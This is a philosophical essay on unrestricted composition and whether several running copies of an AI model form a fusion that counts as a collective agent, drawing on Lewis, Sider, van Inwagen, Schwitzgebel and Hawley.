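# Unrestricted composition and collective AI agents: from whether the group exists to whether it is an agent

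## Parts, wholes and the claim that any things make up a further thing

Unrestricted composition is the metaphysical thesis that any things, however distant or unrelated, make up a further thing. *The Argument from Vagueness* (Korman 2010) gives the example of a nose and the Eiffel Tower, which on this view make up an object located partly in Paris and partly on somebody's face. Philosophers who hold the thesis are called universalists. The thesis belongs to mereology, the study of how parts relate to wholes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003) traces the subject back to the Presocratics, though its modern formal versions date from Stanisław Leśniewski's work of 1916 and a 1940 paper by Henry Leonard and Nelson Goodman. Most people who argue about composition are thinking of things like hammers, cats and clouds, but the thesis also covers computers. There it bears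 on a question of some practical importance, which is whether many copies of an AI model running side by side form a group that is itself an agent, or whether there are only the copies.

Suppose a cloud provider is running three copies of the same model. One writes a payment module for a software company. Another tests the module and sends bug reports back to the writer. The third, in a data center on a different continent, translates a restaurant menu for an unrelated customer. Each is an *instance*, a running copy of an AI model with its own context (the text it is working from) and its own task. Any collection of instances is an *assembly*, whether or not they interact, so the writer and the tester form an assembly, and so do the tester and the translator. Most people would be more willing to call the first pair "a thing" than the second. A universalist holds that each pair makes up an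 object, in exactly the same sense.

### Part, overlap and fusion

By convention, mereologists usually count everything as a part of itself, which makes the definitions shorter. They call a thing's other parts its *proper* parts. The parts of a thing's parts are also parts of the thing, so if a chip is part of a server and the server is part of a rack, the chip is part of the rack. Two things *overlap* when they have a part in common, as two terraced houses do if they share a wall.

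A *fusion* of some things is a thing that meets two conditions:

- it has all of them as parts;
- every part of it overlaps at least one of them.

The overlap condition ensures that a fusion has no part that is separate from all the things fused. Any two servers in a data center are parts of it, but the data center is not their fusion, because its cooling plant overlaps neither. When philosophers say that some things *compose* another, they often also require that the things not overlap each other, as *When Are Objects Parts?* (van Inwagen, 1987) does. On van Inwagen's definition, the bricks of a brick house compose it, and so do its north and south halves, if there are such things.

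There is nothing here about contact, cooperation or likeness. Nor does the definition settle whether any fusions exist. It only fixes what one would have to be like. (Whether a team or a company is the fusion of its members is a separate and disputed matter.)

Van Inwagen calls the question of existence the *special composition question*: under what conditions do some things compose a further thing? He also puts it in a practical form, asking what an omnipotent inquirer would have to do to get some non-overlapping objects to compose something.

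One possible answer is that nothing would ever make several objects compose a further thing. This is mereological nihilism, the thesis that nothing has proper parts. A nihilist can accept that there are countless tiny partless things, which philosophers call simples, and that some of them are arranged like a table, but denies that there is a table in addition to them. The universalist answer is that no one needs to do anything, because the objects already compose something.

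Van Inwagen calls the answers between these extremes moderate. They hold that some things compose something and others do not, which is surely what most people believe before they have thought about it. A hammer head and a handle make up a hammer once someone has fixed them together, but make up nothing while they lie at opposite ends of the room. It is hard to say what makes the difference. Van Inwagen considers contact, but he thinks no new object comes into being when two people shake hands. He thinks the same if their fingers become paralyzed mid-handshake so that nobody can pull them apart, if one of them had glue on his palm, or if a surgeon joins twin sisters at the wrist so well that no boundary remains. In each case he finds only two people attached to each other. His own answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) reports it, is that some things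 compose something if and only if their activities constitute a life. On that answer there are cats and people but no hammers, and presumably no servers.

Universalism is a thesis about which objects exist, and it leaves open what kinds they belong to. If some atoms are arranged like a turkey, a universalist must accept that they compose something, but can still deny that it is a turkey. Universalism also implies that two people who shake hands do not bring a new object into existence. Their fusion has existed for as long as both of them have, and the handshake only turns it from a scattered object into a connected one. Similarly, the fusion of the writer and the tester does not begin with the first bug report. It existed when the two had nothing to do with each other, and it will outlast the project if they both do.

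Van Inwagen turns this feature into an objection. He supposes that the atoms that composed him ten years ago all still exist, though none of them is in his body any more. If universalism is true, they now compose a very thin shell of scattered matter. And if their arrangement makes no difference to whether they compose something, it is hard to see why it should make a difference to *which* thing they compose. So the shell is the same object they composed ten years ago, which was van Inwagen, but he is not a thin shell of matter. The argument assumes that a person is wholly present at each moment of his life. A universalist who thinks that people and atoms extend through time, with earlier and later parts, can answer that only the earlier stretches of those atoms were ever parts of him. Van Inwagen grants that his conclusion depends on the assumption, but says he finds the alternative unintelligible.

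### "Bald", and what makes a word vague

Universalism sounds odd, so one would want a strong reason to believe it. Much of its popularity comes from an argument about vagueness. The usual example of a vague word is "bald".

Some people are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and some are *borderline cases*, to whom the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. According to the American philosopher David Lewis, such cases arise because speakers never decided exactly what the word applies to. Noonan (2025), in *A Flaw in Sider's Vagueness Argument for Perdurantism*, quotes Lewis's slogan, "Vagueness is semantic indecision", and his example of the Australian Outback. Many tracts of land have exact but slightly different borders, and nobody has chosen one of them as what "the Outback" names.

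"Bald" works the same way. *Against Vague Existence* (Sider 2003) uses hair counts of about a hundred. One possible meaning of the word covers everyone with fewer than 100 hairs, another covers everyone with fewer than 101, and so on. Each of these is a *precisification* of "bald", an exact meaning consistent with how people use the word. A man with exactly 100 hairs counts as bald if the limit is 101 but not if it is 100. His hairs can be counted, so the case is unclear only because it is unsettled which meaning the word has.

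Supervaluationists hold that a sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither, so "he is bald" is neither true nor false of the man with 100 hairs. Epistemicists think that exactly one precisification gives the real meaning and that nobody can know which. Sider points out that both camps use precisifications, which is all he requires of a theory of vagueness.

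### The argument from vagueness

Lewis published the argument in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), and Sider developed it from 1997 onward. In outline:

1. If some things compose something and others do not, there can be a gradual series of cases that runs from definite non-composition to definite composition, with only tiny differences between neighbors.
2. Any such series contains either a sharp cutoff or borderline cases of composition.
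3. A sharp cutoff would be arbitrary, so there is none.
4. If there were borderline cases of composition, some numerical sentence could be indeterminate. (A *numerical sentence* is true just when there are exactly *n* things, for some particular *n*, and uses logical vocabulary alone.)
5. Numerical sentences contain no vague word, so they cannot be indeterminate.
6. Therefore "sometimes" is the wrong answer. Either any things whatever compose something, or no things ever do.

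Suppose someone holds that instances compose a further thing only when they are well enough integrated. In the first case of the series, the writer and the tester run in complete isolation. In the next they exchange one message a day, in the next two, and so on up to constant traffic and a shared memory. If there are only the two instances at the start and a further thing at the end, the further thing must first appear somewhere in between, perhaps at 412 messages a day. It is hard to see why a new object would exist with the 412th message and not without it. A sharp line would be tolerable for "bald", since people could agree on one for some purpose, but whether there is an extra object in the world does not look like something people can settle by agreement.

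So the moderate will probably reply that there is no sharp line, only a stretch of borderline cases. For "bald" that would be the right reply, and the puzzle would more or less end there. Composition is different because it affects how many things there are. Korman imagines a universe that contains nothing except a handle and a head (neither of which has parts of its own) and whatever the two compose. If they compose a hammer, there are three things. If they don't, there are two. If it is a borderline matter whether they do, then it is unsettled whether there are two things or three. Now look at the sentence for *n* = 2:

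∃x∃y(x ≠ y ∧ ∀z(z = x ∨ z = y))

The claim that exactly two things exist can be written as "There is an x and there is a y, x is not the same thing as y, and anything at all is either x or y." If it is unsettled whether there are exactly two things, this sentence is neither definitely true nor definitely false. On Lewis's account of vagueness, some word in it must then have several precisifications, which are rival meanings that speakers have failed to choose between. But the only words in it are "there is", "anything", "is the same as", "not", "and" and "or", and it is hard to think of such rival meanings for any of these.

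There is one wrinkle. Many philosophers believe in numbers and sets, of which there are infinitely many in any possible universe. If those count as things, every numerical sentence is plainly false and the argument never starts. The full version therefore contains a predicate C, for "concrete":

∃x∃y(Cx ∧ Cy ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z(Cz → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

Korman treats C as shorthand for a list: not a number, not a set, not a proposition, and so on. If each item on the list is exact, C is exact too, so it doesn't let vagueness back in even though "concrete" is not a very clear word.

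The conclusion is that composition occurs either always or never. Getting from there to "always" requires a further reason to reject nihilism, the view that it never occurs. Van Inwagen rejects nihilism because people exist and are not simples. Nihilism would also be of little use to someone who wants to accept that a single instance exists but deny that the assembly does. An instance that runs across several chips has proper parts if anything does, so a nihilist must deny that either exists.

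### Ways of resisting it

There are three main responses. Van Inwagen accepts that existence can be vague. In some cases, he holds, there is no fact of the matter about whether a further object exists, and this vagueness is in the world rather than in language. Others, such as Ned Markosian, accept sharp cutoffs and hold that nothing explains why they fall where they do. Carmichael (2011), in *Vague Composition Without Vague Existence*, proposes that in a borderline case a further object definitely exists, and the only vague matter is whether the things compose it.

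None of these is free. Vague existence means giving up the account of vagueness that works so well for "bald", if Sider is right that nobody can describe rival precisifications of "there is" without taking a side on what there is. Sharp cutoffs seem arbitrary, but it is not clear how bad that is. Nolan (2004), in *Vagueness, Multiplicity and Parts*, goes through what the charge of arbitrariness could mean and finds only one version with any force, which is that a theory with a cutoff is less simple than a theory without one. That is a fair point in favor of universalism, but it has nothing to do with vagueness. If the complaint is that a cutoff would be a brute fact, then unrestricted composition looks like a brute fact as well. (Nolan is a self-described fan of unrestricted composition, so this is not special pleading.)

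Merricks (2005), in *Composition and Vagueness*, objects to an earlier step in Lewis's argument. Lewis thinks moderates believe in composites because certain things stick together or act jointly, which are vague conditions. Merricks replies that most moderates start from the belief that people and cats exist and that the sum of all noses and ice sculptures does not. They have no formula for composition, so Merricks sees no reason to assume that the true one is vague.

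Carmichael's proposal challenges step 4. Suppose some simples drift about loosely, not quite unified enough to make up a cloud. Carmichael holds that there is definitely an object in that region, a "proto-cloud", and that it is vague whether the simples are parts of it. The number of things is then definite (the simples plus one), even though composition is vague. Noonan argues that Sider cannot consistently reject this. Sider holds that all vagueness is linguistic and that "there is" is not vague. So if it is vague whether there is a fusion of two simples, the vagueness must come from the word "fusion". On some precisification of that word, then, something is their fusion. Because "there is" is not vague, that thing exists on every precisification of "fusion". So there are definitely three things, the two simples and this further one, and step 4 fails.

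As Noonan says, Lewis's own version of the argument survives because Lewis assumed from the start that "part" is exact. Someone might doubt this in the case of software. The writer and the tester may run from a single copy of the model's weights in memory, and it may be unclear whether that copy is part of the writer or just something the writer uses. A follower of Lewis can treat this case like the Outback. There are several exact physical objects, some of which include the weights and some of which don't, and nobody has settled which of them "the writer" refers to. The vagueness is then in the name, and "part" stays exact. So the argument is good for anyone who thinks all vagueness is in language and takes "part" to be exact, but much less persuasive to everyone else. The sections below grant unrestricted composition and ask what follows.

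### How many fusions there are

If every selection of one or more instances has a fusion, we can count the fusions. Call the three instances in the example W, T and M, for writer, tester and menu translator. There are seven non-empty selections: W, T, M, WT, WM, TM and WTM. Each instance is either in a selection or out of it, so *n* instances allow 2ⁿ selections, including the empty one. Standard mereology has no fusion of nothing, which Cotnoir and Varzi (2021), in *Classical Mereology*, express by describing the models of the theory as complete Boolean algebras without a bottom element. So *n* instances have at most 2ⁿ − 1 fusions, which is 1,023 for ten instances and 1,073,741,823 for thirty.

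These totals include the single instances, since a thing is its own fusion. Without them, three instances give four larger objects and ten give 1,013. The totals exclude objects made from pieces of instances, such as half of the writer together with half of the tester, though a universalist believes that these exist too. They also rest on the assumption, which van Inwagen makes explicit, that the same things never compose two different objects at the same time. People who think that a statue and its clay are two objects in one place would count more objects.

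The formula gives an upper bound because instances can share hardware, and then different selections may have the same fusion. In mereology, if x is part of y, the fusion of x and y is just y. Suppose, for simplicity, that an instance is nothing more than the chips it runs on. One instance runs on chips A and B, another on B and C, and a third on A and C. Any two of them together include all three chips, so every selection of two or more has the same fusion. That makes four objects, rather than the formula's maximum of seven. If all three instances ran on exactly the same chips, there would be only one.

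Sharing parts does not always reduce the number of fusions. The count stays at 2ⁿ − 1 exactly when every instance has some part that overlaps none of the others, because a fusion then contains that part only if the instance is one of the things fused. Instances on the same chips commonly share the model's weights, but each keeps separate working memory for its own conversation. If that memory counts as part of the instance, there are still 2ⁿ − 1 fusions.

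All of this presupposes that instances are concrete things. The argument from vagueness covers only concrete things, because its numerical sentences count only concrete objects and, as Nolan points out, no gradual series of cases leads from propositions to puppies. Mereologists do discuss abstract things with parts, so a universalist could try to extend the thesis to them, but would need another argument. Van Inwagen cannot conceive of an object that has him and the color blue as parts.

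Whether AI instances are concrete depends on what one takes them to be. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists four candidates from the philosopher David Chalmers for what a chatbot user is talking to: the model itself, the hardware that serves it, a "virtual instance" spread over a distributed system, and a thread. Chalmers's talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2026) rejects abstract models and pieces of hardware in favor of virtual entities bound to the memory thread of a conversation. If an instance were the abstract model, the writer, the tester and the translator would all be the same thing, and there would be no group to ask about. If an instance is the hardware, unrestricted composition applies directly, allowing for the fact that some instances share chips.

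Virtual entities are harder to classify as abstract or concrete. If a thread is only a pattern that could occur anywhere, it is abstract and the argument does not apply to it. If it is something that happens in particular machines at particular times, it is concrete, but it is more like a process than a hammer, and the universalist has to hold that processes have fusions too. The phrase "running copy" suggests the second reading, because a running copy starts at a certain moment, takes up memory in a certain building, and stops when somebody shuts it down.

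## The argument that moves the question from existence to predication

If instances are concrete things, and any concrete things have a fusion, then the writer and the tester make up an object, and so do the tester and the menu translator. People who work on AI safety nevertheless see an important difference between pairs like these. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) starts from the question of when it makes sense to view a group of agents as one collective agent, and contrasts a well-organized team with a random assortment of individuals who each go their own way. A universalist can accept that contrast but has to explain it by something other than which groups exist.

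### The five steps

The reasoning that takes a universalist from there to a question about the word "agent" is short:

1. Any instances have a fusion.
2. If some instances make up a collective agent, that agent is their fusion.
3. So whether they make up a collective agent depends on whether their fusion is an agent.
4. Unrestricted composition leaves open what fusions are like, apart from which parts they have.
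5. So the open question is whether a predicate, "is an agent", applies to an object that exists in any case.

(A predicate is an expression that is true of some things and false of others, such as "is bald" or "weighs a ton".)

It is easiest to see what step 1 contributes by leaving it out. Call the instances the *xx*. Given step 2, the claim that they make up a collective agent comes to this:

∃y(y is a fusion of the xx ∧ y is an agent)

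Without step 1, this could be false either because the instances have no fusion or because their fusion is not an agent. Given step 1, they do have a fusion, so this can be false only if that fusion is not an agent.

Critics are most likely to reject step 2, because a team can apparently replace its members and carry on, and it is not obvious that a fusion can. Step 2 does have defenders, such as Hawley (2017), who argues in *Social Mereology* that committees, book groups and bands are concrete things with human beings among their parts.

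*How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the question of whether seventeen Claude instances are one agent or seventeen. Seventeen instances can have as many as 131,071 fusions. If making up one object were enough for some instances to be an agent, there would be 131,071 agents, an answer nobody gives. So the existence of a fusion doesn't settle whether it is an agent. The paper proposes looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, which some of the fusions might have and most presumably don't.

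A condition that every assembly meets cannot separate group agents from mere aggregates. Every assembly has a fusion, has its instances as parts, and takes up space wherever they run. If the writer and the tester form a group agent but the tester and the translator do not, none of these conditions can explain why, because both pairs meet all of them. If we called every assembly an agent, we would need another word to distinguish a team from a random assortment.

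A similar problem arises in computer science. *Spacetimes with Semantics (II), Scaling of agency, semantics, and tenancy* (2015) models systems as agents that make promises to one another, and allows an observer to draw a line around any collection of agents and call it a "super-agent". Some collections behave as a single entity because of interior promises, which their members make to each other. A universalist would disagree about the observer's role, since on that view the object exists whether or not anyone draws a line around it. But both views need a further condition to distinguish cohesive collections from the rest.

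The five steps also change what it means for a collective agent to form. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* describes the worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a super-agent with goals and capabilities that no member has. If the argument is right, the systems' fusion already existed and becomes an agent at that point, much as a person becomes a parent, so the useful question is when it began to meet the conditions for agency.

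### What a whole gets from its parts

*Plenitude and derivative ontology* (Sider 2025) explains that the thesis about composition itself contributes little to inferring what a whole is like from what its parts are like. This addresses a possible objection that step 4 is too modest because knowing everything about the parts would tell us what the whole is like.

Sider discusses principles of plenitude, which posit a great many objects so that none is arbitrarily favored over its rivals. The standard example is unrestricted composition, the claim that any things compose something. He observes that positing many objects does not serve this purpose unless they have many features to match. Lewis's account of the Outback, for instance, needs many tracts of land with different borders. But unrestricted composition is not a claim about space, so it does not even imply that composite objects have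 borders. One has to add a rule, roughly that a composite object is located wherever its parts are.

That simple rule is enough for location. Mass is nearly as easy, since the masses of parts that don't overlap add up, so the fusion of two 20-kilogram servers weighs 40 kilograms. Sider doesn't expect a simple rule for most other properties, because different properties derive from the parts in different ways. The Outback, for example, has geological features as well as borders, and every tract that is a candidate for being the Outback must have whatever features the Outback definitely has. No general rule derives those features from the features of grains of sand.

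Instead, Sider gives a general description of the properties that composite objects could have. He starts with simples, which he calls atoms (they need not be the atoms of chemistry), and with their fundamental properties and relations. The properties of composite objects are roughly those that concern what an object's atoms are like and how they are related to each other and to atoms elsewhere. One example is being composed of two atoms that are five feet apart. Another is being composed of atoms *a* and *b*, where *b* is five feet from some negatively charged atom. An object could lose this second property through a change outside it. Sider assumes that even being in pain belongs in this collection, though he does not claim that "is in pain" *means* anything about atoms. Agency would presumably belong there too. He suspects that he will have to add properties defined by causal role, and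 agency looks like one of those.

For Sider, whether a particular composite object *a* is F is then a further question for lexical semantics, the study of what words mean. The question is which object "a" names and which property "F" stands for. In "the payment team is an agent", it may be unclear which of several overlapping fusions "the payment team" names, and which of many available properties "agent" stands for.

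Moving the question from existence to predication doesn't make it merely verbal. Once the two expressions have definite meanings, what happens in the machines determines whether the sentence is true. Whether the fusion weighs 40 kilograms is also a question about whether a predicate applies, and we answer it with a scale.

Agency is clearly not like location or mass. Suppose that each of the three instances is an agent. The fusion of the tester and the translator then has two agents as parts, but there is no reason to think that it wants or does anything as a whole. A person, meanwhile, is an agent made of cells, none of which is an agent in the same sense. So having agents as parts is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an agent.

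We can also show that no simple inheritance rule will work if the two pairs really do differ. Imagine a rule that takes as its input whether each part is an agent, and gives as its output whether the fusion is. For the writer and the tester the input is "yes, yes". For the tester and the translator it is "yes, yes" again. The rule must therefore give both pairs the same answer, and if one fusion is an agent and the other isn't, it gets one of them wrong. The difference has to lie in how the members are related, or in features of theirs that the rule ignores. (The idea that a corporation is itself an agent, and does more than aggregate the agency of its members, also appears in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026).)

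On Sider's picture, the atoms and their relations settle whether a given fusion is an agent, so none of this makes agency mysterious. But nobody can work out the answer just from the fact that the fusion exists.

### Schwitzgebel on the United States

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) argues in this order about consciousness rather than agency. He first argues that scattered things can be entities, and only then asks whether one of them, the United States, meets the usual criteria for being conscious.

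Schwitzgebel calls the prejudice against scattered entities "contiguism". To weaken it, he imagines Sirian supersquids, intelligent sea animals whose brains lie mostly in their thousand tentacles. The tentacles communicate by light signals, so they can detach and roam the sea with hardly any disruption to the animal's thinking. He expects readers to agree that a supersquid is one entity and, if they are materialists, that it is conscious. He also imagines Antarean antheads, which look like woolly mammoths, hold jobs and make good conversation, but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. The antheads love Shakespeare, although no individual insect has any idea who he is.

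Materialists usually say that brains are special because of features such as sophisticated information processing, flexible pursuit of goals and some representation of oneself. Schwitzgebel argues that the United States has all of these. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If we count 1/300 of the stimulation of those cells as information from other people, we get 3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300, which is also 10¹⁴. He admits that quantity isn't enough, since a huge download wouldn't be conscious, so he turns to what the country does with its information. Its army goes around a mountain, its scientists watch for dangerous asteroids, and its Census Bureau counts its own members. He thinks it responds to threats and opportunities no less intelligently than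 a small mammal.

One can doubt that this is enough for consciousness, partly because the estimate of 1/300 is obviously made up. But these doubts are about whether the country meets the criteria, not whether it exists. The same is true of the four objections that Schwitzgebel answers at length. He draws one from Andy Clark's work, which suggests that consciousness might require very fast synchrony of the kind found inside a brain. Fred Dretske objected that the country's representations depend on its citizens' conscious states, and Daniel Dennett objected that it is unhelpful to ascribe consciousness to something so unlike a human being.

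The remaining objection, which Chalmers suggested without endorsing, is the most interesting one for AI. Perhaps the country's abilities come almost entirely from those of its people, and hardly at all from how they interact. If two intelligent homunculi controlled an anthead from inside its hump, talking to each other all day, one could plausibly grant each of them a mind and deny one to the anthead. The writer and the tester look much like these homunculi, because each is highly capable by itself and they exchange only code and bug reports.

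Schwitzgebel does not rely on unrestricted composition. He mentions an object made up of a shoe, the Eiffel Tower and the rings of Saturn only as something that a liberal ontology would allow. A universalist can accept that scattered objects exist without further argument, but must also accept the fusion of the United States, Germany and South Africa. Schwitzgebel contrasts the United States with that fusion by how many things the United States does, so even his contrast between two collections of people is based on behavior.

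A skeptic can try to rule out all group minds at once by restricting what the predicate applies to. Hilary Putnam stipulated that no organism that can feel pain has a decomposition into parts that can each feel pain. A similar rule for agency would mean that no assembly of agents is an agent. Schwitzgebel has never seen a good justification for such rules, and he repeats an objection of Ned Block's. If tiny conscious creatures took over the jobs of your neurons without changing your behavior, Putnam's rule would imply that you were no longer conscious, even though you would still say you were.

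Schwitzgebel leaves open whether roads and computers belong to the body of the United States or to its environment. The same question arises for the shared files and scheduling software of a multi-agent system. If these are parts of the agent, step 2 needs a small change to identify the agent with the fusion of the instances and these files and software. A universalist can accept this without any new commitment, because universalism already implies that the larger fusion exists.

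### "There is no such thing"

If composition is restricted, anyone who doubts that a group could have a mind can reply that the group does not exist. In Block's thought experiment about the Chinese nation, a vast number of people signal to one another so that together they carry out the functions of a brain. Functionalists think that having a mind is a matter of carrying out the right functions, so they seem committed to a conscious nation, which strikes most people as absurd. But as Bailey and Brenner (2020) explain in *Why Composition Matters*, one can reply that the people do not compose a nation, so there is nothing there to be conscious. The same reply works for many similar thought experiments. It also assumes that things cannot have mental states collectively unless they compose something that has them.

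Universalists have to give up this reply. They think the people do compose something, so they must either say what it lacks or accept that it is conscious. Likewise, they cannot dismiss collective AI agents by saying that nothing exists beyond the copies for agency to belong to. This is a loss, because the reply needed no theory of consciousness or agency. But the reply may have been too convenient. If things had to touch to compose anything, a supersquid would stop existing, and stop thinking, every time it sent its limbs off to hunt.

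Unrestricted composition also rules out an argument for collective agents. Even if a multi-agent system runs smoothly, we can't infer that it is one agent from the fact that it is one thing, because the tester plus the translator is also one thing.

Suppose an engineer looks at the tester and the translator and says, "There is no team here, and nothing at all except two separate instances." Universalists would rather not tell her she is wrong. Lewis's advice for such cases, which Lando quotes in *Expansionism and Mereological Universalism*, was "Restrict quantifiers, not composition". Quantifiers are expressions like "there is", "everything" and "nothing", and speakers often use them to talk about only some of what exists. In *Unrestricted composition and restricted quantification*, Korman (2007) describes a man who looks in the fridge and says there is no beer, without denying that there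 is beer at the pub. Similarly, the engineer may be talking only about the kinds of things that interest engineers, which don't include the fusion.

The universalist doesn't even need the restriction for the first half of her remark. "Team" is a predicate, so if none of the fusions meets the conditions for being a team, then "nothing here is a team" is true without any restriction. She needs Lewis's advice only for claims about how many things there are, or claims that there is nothing else.

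The advice also explains why it can seem vague how many things there are in a server room. In the passage Noonan reproduces, Lewis says that quantifiers are not vague "so long as they are unrestricted". Nobody has laid down exactly which objects are worth an engineer's attention, so a count restricted to those objects can be vague even though an unrestricted count is not.

Korman thinks there is remarkably little evidence that people talk this way. If you tell the man at the fridge that there is beer at the pub, he will say that you misunderstood him, because he already knew about that beer. But someone who sees a bowling ball and a feather on a table and says "there are only two things on the table" has never thought of a third thing made up of the ball and the feather, and gives no sign of having set one aside. Korman advises universalists to admit that ordinary speakers are mistaken here,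 and reasonably so, since the arguments for strange fusions are highly theoretical.

Lando, who accepts universalism, agrees that ordinary speakers don't deliberately leave anything out, but he doesn't conclude that they are wrong. On his account, they begin with a small domain of familiar objects, which grows as they notice or learn about more things. The claim that there are only two things can therefore be true at an early stage.

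Korman's objection seems right as far as it goes, and universalists should probably stop assuming that common sense supports them. But it makes little difference to the question about agents. Whether the engineer has restricted her quantifier, overlooked the fusion or started from a small domain, her remark that nothing else is there gives us no reason to deny that the fusion exists. The remark "There is no team here", however, may well be based on something she knows about how the instances work, and it is evidence about whether the predicate applies.

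### How cheap is existence?

If there is an object for every assembly, it may seem unimportant whether some particular object exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Judith Jarvis Thomson's comparison of reality to "an over-crowded attic", with some interesting contents and a lot of junk.

Bailey and Brenner might seem to show that we should care whether there are any composite objects. They argue that disputes about this have substantive consequences, and that a dispute with substantive consequences is itself substantive. Similarly, Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas matter to more than pea breeders because of what follows from them about inheritance. If there are no composite objects, then there are no organisms with parts, so we are not such organisms. And if we are organisms, it is doubtful that anyone could survive death by uploading their mind to a computer. Bailey and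 Brenner also discuss theories on which courts, nations and unions are composite objects. If every collection of things composes something, there are plenty of objects that could be these groups. If only rigidly bonded things compose something, there are far fewer, and if nothing does, the theories are false.

Bailey and Brenner's case gives good reason to think that a lot depends on whether universalism is true. Suppose that only rigidly bonded things compose anything. Then instances in separate data centers have no fusion, and by step 2 they make up no collective agent, however well they work together. But the five-step argument starts from universalism. If composition is unrestricted, it is easy to establish that a fusion exists, and nothing in Bailey and Brenner's case counts against that. They also say explicitly that they have shown only that the dispute matters, not that there is strong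 evidence on either side or any hope of settling it.

They allow for a critic, "Professor Unmoved", who agrees that many disputes appear to involve composition but denies that the phenomena require it. They don't try to refute this critic. In the case of AI, Unmoved would say that the writer and the tester can jointly do everything a collective agent does, whether or not they compose an object. A nihilist could say this too. The nihilist would not ask whether the fusion is an agent, but could still ask whether the instances are arranged in the way that is supposed to make a group an agent, and would look for the answer in the same message logs, shared files and patterns of behavior.

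Sider's paper ends with a view on which existence requires even less. Suppose that the facts about composite objects are nothing over and above the facts about atoms, and that we can truly say "there is a table" because of how we have chosen to use "there is". Sider argues that a restriction on composition could then be arbitrary without being objectionable, because the arbitrariness would be in our choice of language and not in the world. Plenitude was meant to avoid arbitrariness, so it becomes less important, and step 1 loses some of its support.

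Someone who takes this view might decide to use "there is" in a way that implies the writer and the tester do not compose an object. That decision would change nothing in the data centers. The two instances would exchange code and bug reports as before, and any feature of those exchanges that made it reasonable to treat the two as a single agent would remain.

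## What the word "agent" would have to apply to

The five-step argument depends on the premise that a collective agent is the fusion of its members. If the agent were something else, a guarantee that the fusion exists would have no bearing on whether the agent does. One main alternative is that the agent is a further object that its members make up but are not identical to, as many philosophers think a statue is distinct from its clay. The other is that there is no single object, and "agent" applies to the members together.

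One example is enough to compare them. A laboratory runs ten instances in two capacities. As a research team, they design and analyze experiments on battery materials, and as a review board, they decide which battery papers a journal accepts. All ten run continuously, but the team and the board have separate memory files. An instance can open only the file of the group it is currently working for. The team is trying to get a paper on a new electrolyte published by Friday, while the board, which has received the same paper, is trying to delay it until someone repeats the measurements. This would be a bad way to set up a review board, but it is possible. It seems that the team wants the paper published by Friday and the board does not.

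### The fusion

Katherine Hawley's *Social Mereology* defends the view that groups have their members as parts. Hawley points out that her opponents don't usually deny that the people in a book group have a fusion, only that the fusion has the features we attribute to the group. Thomasson, in *The Ontology of Social Groups*, similarly thinks that social groups obviously exist and that philosophers should spend their effort on what groups are. So at least some of the people who work on human groups have already moved from asking whether groups exist to asking what is true of them.

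Hawley observes, in favor of the view, that a book group can fit into a kitchen, make enough noise to wake the baby, and also be a source of prestige in the village. A large material object composed of the readers could easily do all of this. It could also have ordinary physical causes and effects, and its features would unsurprisingly depend heavily on those of its members. She doesn't rely on ordinary language, which is too loose. We say "part of the team" as readily as "member of the team", but we also call people "members" of a gym when they are just customers with contracts.

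The example of the ten instances is a problem for this view, because in standard mereology the same parts never have two fusions. Hawley discusses a human case, the board of the Massachusetts Department of Transportation and the board of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority, which have the same members. If one board meets on Mondays and the other on Tuesdays, they appear to be two things, because by Leibniz's law identical things share all their properties.

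She answers that the two boards are one thing with two roles. During most of 2015 Boris Johnson was both Mayor of London and a member of Parliament, and nobody thinks he was two people. It sounds true that the Mayor answered questions in the London Assembly and the MP did not. Perhaps this is because the verb stands for a different property in each case, answering as Mayor and answering as MP. Or perhaps the MP did answer questions there, and it would only have been misleading to say so. She argues that anyone who insists on two boards has just as much reason to insist that the Mayor and the MP are distinct from each other and from Johnson.

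The reply works for meetings, but agency is a harder case. Johnson is one agent because he has one mind for both jobs. He remembers as Mayor what he learned as an MP, and if his duties in the two offices conflict, he has to decide what to do. Nothing among the ten instances fills the role of that mind. The team can't consult the board's file, and no process weighs the Friday deadline against the doubts about the measurements. If their fusion is a single agent, it is trying both to publish the paper and to delay it.

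A universalist who follows Hawley should therefore make the predicate "is an agent" relative to a role. The fusion is then an agent as the team and also as the board. The five-step argument can accommodate this change, but the number of agents may then differ from the number of objects that are agents.

Another solution suits this example better. If files can be parts of a collective agent, as Hawley allows buildings and equipment to be parts of a corporation, then the ten instances plus the team's file are one fusion, and the ten instances plus the board's file are another. Even standard mereology counts these as two, because their parts differ. This doesn't help with two human committees that have the same members and no equipment, but AI groups with separate memories usually store them in something that could count as a part.

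Suppose next that the laboratory shuts down one of the instances on Wednesday and starts a replacement. The team apparently carries on, but the fusion of the original ten instances does not include the replacement. Lasagni (2024), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, thinks such cases matter especially for organized groups. People generally recognize these groups as agents, so whether the same group exists after a change has ethical implications.

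Hawley replies that having parts doesn't mean having them permanently. Organisms replace their cells, but we still count cells as parts of organisms. That is fair, but the five-step argument also needs a way to identify which fusion the team is. Hawley prefers four-dimensionalism, the view that things have earlier and later parts. On that view, the team can be the fusion of nine instances' periods of service, the tenth's period up to Wednesday, and the replacement's period after that. Universalism implies that this object exists, along with many near-duplicates, some of which include the minute when the replacement was loading. She accepts that there are vast numbers of overlapping groups and that it is often indeterminate which one we mean. Anyone who rejects temporal parts needs another account of how a fusion can change its parts.

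The remaining objection is that parthood is transitive but membership is not. Collins argues in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* that members are material parts of an organization, much as an engine is part of a motorcycle. But if Justice Breyer is part of the Supreme Court, so is his arm, and if an instance is part of the research team, so is every chip that belongs to the instance. Berrutti Bartesaghi argues in *Constituted Group Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, that an account of group agents must respect the non-transitivity of membership, and that no mereological account does, including Collins's and Hawley's. Berrutti Bartesaghi agrees that group agents are material objects, since an action has to originate somewhere, but proposes that members constitute the group without being parts of it.

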